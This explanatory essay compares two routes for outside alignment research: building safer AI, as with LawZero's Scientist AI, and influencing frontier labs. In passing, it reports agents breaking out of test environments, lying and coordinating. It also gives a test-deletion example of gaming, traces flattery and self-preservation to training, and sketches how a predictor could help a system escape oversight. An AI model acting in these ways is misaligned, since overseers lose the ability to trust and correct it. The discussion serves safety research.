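# Building alternative AI systems or influencing frontier labs: two routes for outside alignment agendas

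## Outside alignment agendas and the routes open to them

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to keep those systems under human control as they become more capable. Researchers work on it in universities, nonprofits, start-ups and government agencies, as well as inside the companies that make the leading systems. But only those companies train the leading systems and decide when to release them. Researchers elsewhere who believe they have found a way to make AI safer therefore have a practical problem as well as a scientific one, because their idea has no effect until it reaches a system that people use and somebody else runs.

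Researchers have responded in two broad ways. Some set out to build a safer AI system, or a safety device for existing ones, with their own staff and money. Others try to change what the leading companies do, by giving them better methods, by testing and criticising their models, or by asking governments to step in. Few outside groups have enough money and staff time to do all of this at once.

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads a nonprofit that builds safer AI, wrote an open letter to employees of the leading AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) acknowledges that people inside have vastly more information and resources with which to do good than outsiders do. He still urges those who put safety first to leave, because safety work at the companies sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model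 easier to ship. He writes that his own organisation does not answer to shareholders but is short of time and of people like them.

### Basic terms

Alignment also refers to a property of an AI system. If a programmer asks a system to make a failing test pass and it deletes the test, that is a small failure of alignment, because the system followed the literal request without doing what the programmer wanted.

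A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An outside agenda is an alignment research programme designed and run by people who do not work for a frontier lab. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI lead. Their models Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Google and several Chinese developers are also near the top.

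An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps to complete a task, where a simple chatbot answers a question and stops. In one test Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. Human engineers would have needed between 2 and 17 weeks, by the estimate in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*. (ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British public body that funds research.)

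The usual measure of agents' abilities comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% time horizon of eight hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert eight hours. METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

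Doubling at that rate amounts to a tenfold increase each year. If the trend held, an outside group that started a two-year project today would finish it when agents could handle tasks a hundred times longer than they can now. In the METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A long time horizon doesn't make an agent a full substitute for a member of staff, either. When Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, none met the standard that Epoch would apply to an employee.

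The alignment tax is the extra cost or lost performance of a safer system compared with the best less safe alternative. If a company has a second model check every action its agent takes, and the checks raise running costs by a fifth, the tax is that increase plus any time the agent loses waiting for them.

Competitiveness is how close a safer system comes to the usefulness, price and speed of the systems people would otherwise use. A bookkeeping agent that never misleads its owner, but takes a day to do accounts that a rival finishes in minutes, is not very competitive. Competitiveness varies with the job, though, and the most capable model does not always win. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, an industry newsletter's comparison of new models, that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. For those tasks, a safer system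 would have to compete with cheap models.

Leverage is the change in risk from AI systems per unit of money, staff and time. One researcher might spend a month making a system with a hundred users much safer, while another spends a month finding a dangerous fault in a model with a hundred million users, which the developer then repairs. The second researcher's work probably has far more leverage, but it would have none if the developer ignored the report.

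### Five ways an outside idea can reach deployed AI

Suppose a researcher outside the labs finds a reliable way to tell, before an agent acts, whether the action would do serious damage. She could try any of five ways to put it into use.

1. Replace the frontier system with a safer one. She trains a general AI system of her own with the check built in, and people use it instead of the systems that the labs sell.
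2. Attach a safety component to the frontier system. She turns the check into a guardrail, a separate system that judges an agent's proposed action and blocks it if the risk is too high.
3. Supply a method or tool that the lab adopts. She publishes the technique and the code, and the lab's engineers work them into their own training or monitoring.
4. Persuade the lab to change a decision. She runs the check on a new agent, shows the lab how often the agent would do damage, and convinces its managers to delay the release.
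5. Have a government require the change. She takes her evidence to legislators, who oblige every developer of such agents to use a check of this kind.

In the build route, outsiders pursue an agenda by making a safer AI system to replace existing ones, or a safety component to attach to them. In the influence route, they try to change what frontier labs do, either directly or through governments and the public, by supplying a method, persuading a lab or obtaining a law.

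The five ways differ most in whose agreement the researcher needs. Building a replacement for the labs' systems requires customers but no lab's permission, and it doesn't make those systems any safer for the people who keep using them.

A method or tool has to appeal to a lab's engineers, who are most likely to adopt it when it also helps them with something they already want. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which is developing software for writing code together with a mathematical proof that the code is correct, openly takes this approach. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's then director, David Dalrymple, says that frontier companies are eager for hard new tasks on which to train their models, and that ARIA will release the tools as open source so that the labs can use them for this. METR's staff prototyped an approach in which a developer plans stronger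 safeguards for when tests show more dangerous capabilities. Many AI developers have since adopted policies based on this approach, according to METR, but the developers themselves still have to carry them out.

Persuasion depends on evidence, and the best evidence about a lab's models is often inside the lab, so an evaluator needs access from the company it is judging. METR accepts no funding from AI companies or donations from frontier lab employees, but it uses large amounts of free model access that the companies provide. Its recent work includes an independent assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026, and a brief investigation of how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Findings like these can change a decision if managers take them seriously, but managers are not obliged to.

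A law can bind a lab that outsiders have failed to persuade, but the researcher then needs politicians to agree before the AI systems do damage. In October 2026, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator. Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that their open letter also called for companies to disclose AI breaches. In a letter to lab employees that same month, however, Bengio wrote that he did not think governments were on track to regulate sufficiently in time. These views are consistent, since even a slim chance of a binding rule may be worth a signature, but his doubt about governments helps explain why he is also building alternative AI systems.

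Attaching a component to an existing AI system takes engineering, as the build route does, but its effect depends on the influence route. Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* describes a guardrail that would check whether an agent's proposed action is likely to cause harm and, if so, reject it. The guardrail would protect people only if the company running the agent sent it each proposed action, waited for the verdict and abided by it. That company might be a frontier lab, or a bank or hospital that builds its own product on a model rented from a lab. Either would have to bear the alignment tax, which here includes the expense of the checks, the delay, and the harmless actions blocked by mistake. A group that builds a working guardrail must therefore still convince companies to install it, or convince a government to require it.

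The categories overlap in other places too. The same test result can go to both a lab's managers and a regulator. METR publishes its work for the public, governments and companies, and it also advises the European AI Office under contract. Still, using the scheme means asking who has to do what before an idea makes any deployed system safer, which outside agendas sometimes leave vague.

### Six organisations on the scheme

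LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025, is taking the build route in two ways. It expects its Scientist AI, a system meant to understand and predict without any goals of its own, to act as a guardrail on other developers' agents and eventually to lead to safe advanced AI. ARIA began Safeguarded AI with plans for a component, a "gatekeeper" AI that it hoped would use scientific models and mathematical proofs to reduce the risks of other agents, but has since turned to supplying tools for others to use. Conjecture, a start-up founded by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour according to the Alignment Forum, proposed replacing mainstream designs with "cognitive emulation", meaning AI whose abilities its makers could bound in advance.

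On the influence route, METR both supplies methods and tries to persuade, by measuring agents and publishing assessments of companies. Apollo Research mainly tries to persuade, by testing frontier models for scheming (the covert pursuit of aims their developers did not intend) and reporting the results. In *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI asks governments to prohibit the development of AI systems far more capable than people.

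By mid-2026, two of the three building programmes no longer fitted their original places in the scheme, while the third, LawZero, was still building. ARIA cancelled its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team in late 2025, and the May 2026 thesis for its *Safeguarded AI* programme commits it to a broader set of open-source tools and to demonstrating them in cybersecurity. Leahy announced in March 2026 that Conjecture was winding down and that he would join ControlAI as its US director, moving from the most self-reliant of the five ways to the one that depends on governments.

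## The case for building a different kind of AI outside the labs

Bengio, who is still building at LawZero, has made the fullest case for building alternative AI systems. The argument, without the details of any one design, is as follows.

1. The methods that labs use to train their most capable AI systems give those systems goals that nobody chose.
2. Competition stops the labs from replacing those methods, however worried their staff are.
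3. Governments will not make them do so in time.
4. Another way of training AI could avoid the unwanted goals and still produce something useful.
5. So someone with no shareholders to satisfy must show that this other design works.

The fourth premise depends on how a particular design performs in experiments. The claims about labs and governments apply to any outside builder, and Bengio defended them in two pieces in autumn 2026.

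### Bengio's letter to lab researchers

Bengio addressed his October letter to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He works at the Université de Montréal, where he is a professor, and not at a lab, so the change of mind he describes concerns his own research. He writes that for years he told himself that any catastrophic risks from AI were remote and that other people would deal with them, because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. ChatGPT convinced him that the field was much further along than he had assumed, and that nobody knew how to control the systems it was moving towards. He asks lab staff to think honestly about whether they want to be part of an effort that may end in catastrophe.

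Bengio does not condemn people who stay at the labs. He concedes that they have advantages in information and resources, and he accepts that lab leaders face real constraints from shareholders and competitors. But he rejects the claim that the United States must beat China to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. He also rejects each company's claim that it must win because only it would use the result morally. At most one company can be right about that, and he thinks none is prepared to build such systems safely.

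Bengio explains why worried people stay at the labs by quoting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic the month before. Coxon told *Time* that his colleagues had accepted the race as a fact and concentrated on doing their own work as safely as they could, even if they thought there was a decent chance that it would all spiral out of control. Bengio replies that everyone involved has a choice. He writes that LawZero is running its own race, to avoid a catastrophic loss of control, and can decide its own direction because it has no shareholders.

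LawZero can decline to compete for customers, but its deadline still depends on how fast the labs move. If they build dangerous systems in two years, a safe design that takes five will be too late. Critics have made this objection, according to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, an interview published in May 2026 by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Bengio replies that he sees no better path, and that even a 1% chance of everyone dying justifies trying an approach that might fail. That is a good reason for somebody to try, but it doesn't settle whether a particular researcher would do more good at LawZero or elsewhere.

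### How ordinary training could produce unwanted goals

Bengio gives the fullest defence of the first premise in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September after several incidents in which agents broke out of test environments. He starts from the two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate an enormous body of human writing. People wrote that text in pursuit of their own goals, so a model that imitates it also picks up some of those goals.

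Developers then use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely and penalised behaviour less likely through trial and error. They reward the model for reasoning to checkable answers, completing tasks with software tools, and behaving in ways human raters approve of. The last of these is known as alignment training. After enough of this training, the model acts as if it were still seeking rewards, although developers used the rewards only to adjust it during training.

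Bengio traces two kinds of misbehaviour to this process, flattery and self-preservation. Raters often give higher marks to an answer they like than to one that is true, so a model that learns to please them will sometimes tell people what they want to hear. No developer asks for self-preservation, but it helps with almost any goal because a system that is switched off can't finish its task. Larger models trained for longer are better at finding actions that achieve their goals, so Bengio expects such behaviour to become more serious as capabilities grow.

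Bengio calls these explanations hypotheses. They fit the incidents, but weak containment also fits them to some extent, and labs could strengthen containment without changing how they train their models.

Labs also revise their training. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he would help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude and the written specification for it. He had spent almost seven years at a large philanthropic funder, much of it studying the risks of powerful AI. Lab executives also say that more capable models follow users' intentions better most of the time, though the consequences can be worse when they don't.

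The main dispute is whether revisions of this kind are enough. A lab that writes a better specification still trains its model to imitate text and to earn rewards. If Bengio is right about the mechanism, the new specification changes which goals the model picks up but leaves the source of unwanted goals in place. He calls this a game of cat and mouse, which gets harder for developers as models learn to recognise when someone is testing them. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, has said that nobody can yet align these systems dependably, and that today's methods only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". His account supports the weaker premise that current methods produce unwanted behaviour and nobody has a dependable cure, but it doesn't settle Bengio's stronger claim that no amount of revision will produce one.

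### Competition and the speed of governments

Much of the evidence that competition constrains the labs comes from people who have worked in them. Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of training research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He said that OpenAI's staff had not understood the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had understood them but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

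Coxon left two months before his equity vested, according to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), a blog post on the responsibility of engineers. He had told the *Wall Street Journal* that Anthropic's safety work was sincere, but that anyone under pressure to race has to cut corners.

Two people still at Anthropic backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic, agrees in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026): "Competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety."

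Competition probably discourages labs from trying new designs in particular. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, imagines a leading lab that moves 20% of its staff onto an untested way of training models. If the method fails, the lab will have fallen behind its main competitor. Bengio says the labs have the resources for such an experiment but give all their attention to small improvements in their current approach because they are so focused on staying competitive. Wiblin suggests that a company far behind the leaders might be more willing to take the risk, since it has less to lose.

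Insiders can push back against the race in ways outsiders can't. Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 on the pace of AI development, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By September, more than 1,300 people had signed. OpenAI and Anthropic also took steps to pause some training while they investigated what their agents had done.

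These actions are evidence that the labs are capable of restraint, but weaker evidence that a lab would give up its basic training method. The employees asked for a way to slow down together, as one would expect if they thought their own company couldn't safely slow down alone. Benton adds that companies that agreed to hold back together would currently risk prosecution or lawsuits under antitrust law. In September, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

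Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI research, objects on different grounds. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) accepts that Coxon is sincere, but thinks that many lab employees are out of touch and that this distorts their forecasts. He considers human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, although he takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological risks seriously. He also argues that researchers overestimate how much AI will speed up its own development, because people and their organisations remain bottlenecks. These objections don't undermine what Coxon and Benton say about competition, which they saw at first hand, but they do bear on the third premise, because governments have longer to act if progress is slower than the insiders expect.

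Bengio doubts that governments will regulate AI in time, even though the companies themselves are asking for regulation. He recalls the American offer of 1946 to place atomic weapons under international control, which failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. Events in 2026 give some reason to think he is too pessimistic. Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, Fortune reports, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its capabilities. Coxon's resignation post drew more than 115 million views. Within days the heads of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #81*.

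So governments can move quickly when they want to, but the American restrictions covered only who could use a finished model and when, not how it was trained. To require a different training method, legislators would need one they could point to, and a working alternative would give them one. The case for building would therefore still have some force even if the third premise turned out to be false.

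### What an outside builder could produce

Builders promise three benefits, some of which depend more than others on how good the finished system is. The most obvious is a product that people use instead of a riskier one. Bengio thinks that LawZero's Scientist AI need not cost more than an ordinary model and might even reason better. Wiblin doubts this, arguing that the companies would be investing in the idea if it were true. Bengio replies that the companies don't really understand it, partly because he hadn't yet published the mathematics.

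Another difficulty, raised by Linch in a comment on the interview, is that a system can know as much as its rivals and still achieve less. Linch expects a firm that takes advice from a superhuman adviser to lose to one staffed entirely by superhuman agents. Bengio now says he can turn his predictor into an agent, which would answer this objection if it works. If the safer system never matches frontier systems, though, most of the benefit of a replacement product is lost. It could still do jobs that don't need the best model, or serve as a check on other developers' agents.

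Building outside the labs could also prove that the design is possible. LawZero plans to train small models with its own method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. If the LawZero models turned out to be more honest and no less capable, labs would find it harder to argue that there is no alternative to current training methods, and one might adopt LawZero's. A builder could still provide this evidence without matching the frontier, as long as it fell short for lack of money and not because of a flaw in the design. Small models are limited evidence, however. Bengio himself says that goal-seeking gets more dangerous as models grow, so a method that looks safe in a small model may not be safe in a larger one.

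The last benefit is an institution that answers to the public. At its launch, LawZero (2025) promised to put safety ahead of commercial imperatives. A nonprofit is free of pressure from shareholders, but the public can't choose or remove its directors. In the long run, Bengio would like a coalition of countries to share control of very powerful AI, because he thinks any single company or government would be too likely to abuse it. An independent institution whose models lagged far behind could still advise governments and publish its results, but it would have little say over how the world uses AI because others would own the most capable systems.

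### Who leaves, and what the new builder becomes

No lab employee appears to have published a direct reply to Bengio's letter by early December 2026, but the disagreement is older than the letter. People who favor staying usually argue that labs will build these systems anyway, and will build them less carefully if their most careful employees leave. The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me: Should I work at a frontier AI lab?* takes the opposing view that people who join a lab to do only safety work misunderstand its priorities and incentives.

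In another forum exchange, *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at OpenAI / Anthropic / Deepmind worked on safety?*, one participant would rather labs left nearly ceremonial safety roles unfilled and admitted that they were scaling up recklessly, but concedes that this won't happen. If safety staff left and the labs carried on without admitting anything, the public would be worse informed than before.

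Whether someone should leave a lab probably depends on their job. Coxon worked on pretraining, so his departure slightly reduced the effort going into making models more capable, and it drew a great deal of attention to the risks. If someone who tests agents for deception leaves, the lab may test them less. Bengio appeals to staff who put safety first, but his argument is strongest for those who make models more capable, whatever their motives. People who leave also don't have to build alternative AI systems. Benton, for example, joined METR.

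People who leave the labs to build their own AI may face the same pressures. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), who joined Anthropic in 2024 and left in the summer of 2026, says its founders also believed that more careful people should be developing advanced AI. At first, he writes, the company was unsure whether to do research on capabilities at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. Zarkesh blames a line of reasoning that appeals to altruistic people. If your lab is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead looks like a moral duty, and compromises on safety become easier to justify.

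A developer can follow that reasoning without having shareholders, so LawZero's nonprofit status only partly protects against it. Bengio has suggested that middle powers such as Canada and Britain could overtake the leading labs by making safety their selling point, and he says that a frontier-scale model would cost billions of dollars. Whoever supplied that money might well want the model to beat its competitors. A builder that aimed only to prove that a design works would have less reason to race, but would need someone else to deploy it.

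## How LawZero's Scientist AI is meant to work

LawZero's Scientist AI would estimate how likely statements about the world are to be true. It is LawZero's candidate for a design that avoids unwanted goals and is still useful, and the case for building alternative AI systems needs at least one such design. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed it in February 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* According to LawZero's summary, that paper identifies current training methods as the source of risks ranging from misuse to an irreversible loss of human control. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published the detailed mathematics in July 2026 in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

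*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes agency as a mixture of intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the actions open to a system. LawZero wants a system with a great deal of intelligence and as little as possible of the other two. A simulator of the laws of physics comes close, because it can predict where an apple will fall without having a preference about where it lands. It is difficult to build a similar system from human text, because the people who wrote it do have preferences.

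The design has two learned parts. A generator proposes explanations, and an estimator assigns each one a probability. Together they form the predictor, which the July paper tries to show is safe. Ordinary software called the scaffold passes questions to the predictor and releases or withholds its answers.

### From a sentence to a probability

LawZero would start from the same kinds of text that other developers use, but rewrite them before training, a step called contextualization. Every record becomes either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation gives a measured value, a program's output, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, and where and when. Most text, including most claims in scientific papers, becomes communication acts.

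Even a false sentence then yields a true record, such as "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth." Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would learn to repeat those claims, while a model trained on contextualized text would learn more about the people who make them. Bengio and colleagues say what contextualization must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm, so LawZero still has to show that software can reliably sort and label an enormous body of text.

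Contextualization alone would mostly teach a system who says what. To also get estimates of what is true, the design requires the generator to include "X is true" among the possible explanations whenever somebody is recorded as claiming X. The estimator then has to assign a probability to X itself, even if no record establishes whether X is true.

Suppose a program's readme file contains the sentence "This script deletes only temporary files", and a user wants to know whether running the script will delete any of her documents. The steps would be as follows, using invented numbers.

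1. The contextualization software rewrites the sentence: "The script's author stated in the readme file, on 3 March 2026, that the script deletes only temporary files."
2. The generator proposes an explanation for this record, which is that the script really does delete only temporary files.
3. The estimator judges how likely the explanation is. Say that 70% of similar scripts delete only temporary files, and that 90% of their authors write such a sentence. Of the authors whose scripts delete other things, 30% write it anyway, out of carelessness or malice. By Bayes' rule, the probability is (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.875.
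4. The estimator answers the user's question under each possibility. If the readme is right, the script will delete no documents. If it is wrong, say there is a 40% chance that it will.
5. The system averages the two answers, weighted by their probabilities: 0.875 × 0 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.05. It reports a 5% chance that the user will lose a document.

Suppose the data also include the log of a test run in which the script deleted a photograph. The log is a factual observation that proves the readme wrong, so the answer would rise to 40% or higher, however many people had repeated the author's claim.

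In the real system, a neural network would approximate these calculations. It could also answer the user's question directly in a single pass, which is faster but more prone to contradictions. For harder questions, the generator would propose several sets of explanations and the system would average over them. Training penalises inconsistent probabilities, so the direct answer and the average should come to agree.

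Only the estimator needs to be neutral, because it can give a low probability to a misleading or self-serving argument from the generator. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful prover that nobody has to trust.

The estimator's target is the Bayesian posterior. To calculate it, one would start with a very broad range of possible causal models of the world, give more weight to simpler ones, and reweight them by how well they explain the data. Nobody could do this exactly for so many statements, so the network can only approximate the target. In the July paper, a predictor is "honest" if it approximates the posterior and its answers do not depend on their effects. An honest answer can still be wrong if the predictor has too little data or computing power.

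### Consequence invariance

A model trained on human approval can learn to flatter its raters because its training signal comes from how its answers affect them. LawZero's training signal would come from records collected before training began. The training software would compare the estimator's probabilities with those records and with one another, then adjust the network to reduce the mismatch. No one has to read an answer or act on it, so its effect on people can't influence the adjustment.

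Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance. As an engineering rule, it forbids rewarding, penalising or ranking a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers. The rule applies to the training objective, the method of updating the network and the choice of which saved version to keep.

The mathematical definition is stricter. Let σ be any one-to-one rearrangement of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior (the probabilities assigned before seeing the data). Q(y | x) is the probability that predictor Q gives to statement y in context x, and σQ is the predictor after the rearrangement.

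- A predictor is invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every such σ and every question it can answer.
- A training objective J, which measures a predictor's distance from the posterior, is invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ).
- A training process is invariant if a step from Q to Q′ has the same probability as a step from σQ to σQ′.

The design requires the objective and the training process to be invariant. This means that if two futures are interchangeable under the prior, training must not favour predictors that tend to bring about one of them. The design can't require every predictor produced during training to be invariant, because a partly trained network makes asymmetric errors.

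The paper illustrates this with a marker that moves left or right along a line at random, where published forecasts change the odds of each move. An invariant predictor can't push the marker from both sides towards a point five steps to the right of centre, because that behaviour changes when left and right are swapped. It could still push the marker towards the centre, which the swap leaves in place. The definition therefore excludes a good deal of steering, but how much depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper does not analyse. Invariance is also hard to verify by testing a finished predictor from outside.

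Some forecasts change the outcome they predict. If a trusted system gave a bank a 90% chance of failing, depositors might withdraw their money and cause it to fail. LawZero would therefore train the estimator on conditional questions, such as how likely the bank is to fail if the published forecast is 90%. The scaffold would then search for a forecast that stays accurate once published. If both 2% and 90% would be accurate, it would choose between them using explicit, auditable rules, such as preferring the safer outcome. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to these conditional questions is an open problem.

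LawZero may include events after a predictor's release in later datasets as ordinary records, but it must not use them to select future predictors. This rule could be hard to follow in practice because organisations normally keep the designs that worked well for their users and drop the rest, which is a slow form of selection by consequences.

### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

The safety argument begins with a harmful event, H, which the designers describe in ordinary language. In one example from Bengio and colleagues, the system has reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, perhaps by copying itself to an outside server. In another, a single actor has gained economic, computing or political resources beyond a set limit. Bengio and colleagues don't try to settle which events should count as harmful, which they call a very difficult normative question.

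Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how much doing so would raise the risk of H compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if its released answers, taken together, still raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit called A_safe. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so doubling a one-in-a-million risk counts about as much as doubling a one-in-a-thousand risk.

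One wrong answer is rarely enough to cause this kind of harm. To help a system escape oversight, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger at successive steps, keep its answers consistent, and remain accurate enough elsewhere that people kept using it.

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the design, Bengio compares this to the board game Go. If about one move in a hundred is good and a player needs a hundred good moves to win, random play wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Neural networks learn to win at Go because training rewards winning, whereas Scientist AI's training would contain no comparable reward for causing H.

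The July paper's main theorem turns this into a bound on the training process:

ν_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

- ν_t(dangerous) is the probability that the predictor is dangerous at step t of training. It is a probability because training involves chance, in the network's starting values and in the order of the data.
- R_shell describes networks before training. Sort all the predictors that random starting values could produce into narrow bands according to their error, J. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band.
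- C_bad is the largest factor by which training could multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a band.

If no band had more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and training made them at most a thousand times as common, the chance of producing one would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, applying the two limits to each band and averaging the results. Showing that the limits are small is the hard part, and the authors acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice.

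An appendix gives a more detailed bound for a single band B:

exp(K_B + K_μ + log N_H − d_B Ψ_B)

Here d_B is roughly the number of questions on which predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ_B measures how fast dangerous predictors become rarer as that number grows. N_H counts the patterns of error that could cause the harm. K_μ stands for any bias towards danger in the starting networks, and K_B for any accidental clue in the training signals that would lead training towards dangerous predictors. Because d_B is extremely large, the authors expect the negative term to outweigh the rest.

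They also imagine a mental-health chatbot that could do severe harm only if the predictor misjudged 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem does not assume independence, and the authors call the numbers illustrative.

Real errors often share a cause. A predictor that wrongly learned that gradual flattery is harmless might fail on all 10,000 turns for that one reason. The share of dangerous predictors would then be nearer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The bound would still hold, but it would be too loose to be reassuring. The appendix acknowledges a version of this problem. Dangerous predictors stop being rare if the harmful errors follow directions in which networks can vary widely with little change in their total error.

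For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, the paper offers a simpler result. With enough computing power, the predictor converges on the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior. This reassurance applies only once the predictor has converged, and every predictor that people actually use will have stopped short of that point.

### Assumptions and exclusions

Besides small values for C_bad and R_shell, the safety argument relies on several conditions.

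- Training is consequence-invariant, and the scaffold makes its choices only by explicit, audited criteria.
- The prior and the data are neutral, so nobody has selected them to steer what the predictor does after release.
- The ideal posterior is itself safe behind the filter. This needs separate checking, because many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together add an unacceptable one.

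The argument for accuracy depends on three further assumptions. The best explanations of what people say must usually involve facts about the world, the estimator must interpret statements as people intend them, and its estimates must approach the posterior on the questions users actually ask. Bengio and colleagues support these assumptions with informal arguments and say researchers should test them in any working system.

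The theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, which may differ from the harm that would actually occur. If the data contain no evidence that a new chemical is toxic, an honest predictor may predict that it is safe, and that predictor won't count as dangerous under the theorem.

Fornasiere and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, hostile questions, honest and uncoordinated errors caused by too little data or computing power, the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, and situations in which several predictors interact. To address misuse, they suggest restricting the public to factual questions and barring questions about how people would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to synthesise LSD.

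LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes agentic extensions as a direction of current research. Because the existing safety argument excludes agents, those extensions would need a separate one.

According to the same press release, there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That fairly summarizes the theory, in which the errors needed for sustained deception also raise the training error. But a cautious system could still be less useful, because even an accurate answer doesn't help the person who asked if the system withholds it.

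### The authors' own list of objections

One of the objections Bengio and colleagues answer in the paper is that sorting statements into facts and claims seems to require a view on whether moral statements can be true at all. They reply that "A said that torture is wrong" is a true record whatever one thinks about morality. This reply works for the training data, but they acknowledge it also means that Scientist AI offers no guarantee of finding moral truth.

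Another objection is that the system will rarely see factual statements outside mathematics and science, and so may not learn what "X is true" means for politics or gossip. The paper's answer is the rule that makes the generator offer "X is true" as an explanation whenever somebody claims X, which gives the estimator practice in every domain. The paper predicts that factual explanations will win because one fact can account for many people's remarks. That seems plausible where people report what they have seen. But in a field where most sources copy each other, the best explanation of a remark may be that it was already popular.

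A more familiar worry is that any capable system trained to reduce its errors will learn to make the world more predictable, or to acquire more computing power. According to the Scientist AI proposal, training never measures error on events that follow the predictor's release, so it never rewards the predictor for influencing them. The predictor can still learn to predict the effects of its own answers, but training doesn't select it for causing those effects.

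A network could still develop an internal process with a goal of its own, even though nothing in training rewarded having one. The authors argue that such a process, whatever its origin, would have to produce a coordinated pattern of underestimated risks, and that few predictors at any level of error do this. This is probably the weakest part of the case. Training has to find networks that reason well, which are also extremely rare among random ones. If the mechanisms that produce good reasoning also tend to produce goals, training could find dangerous predictors without any signal that rewards danger. The authors' quantity K_B would reflect such a correlation, but they have not measured it.

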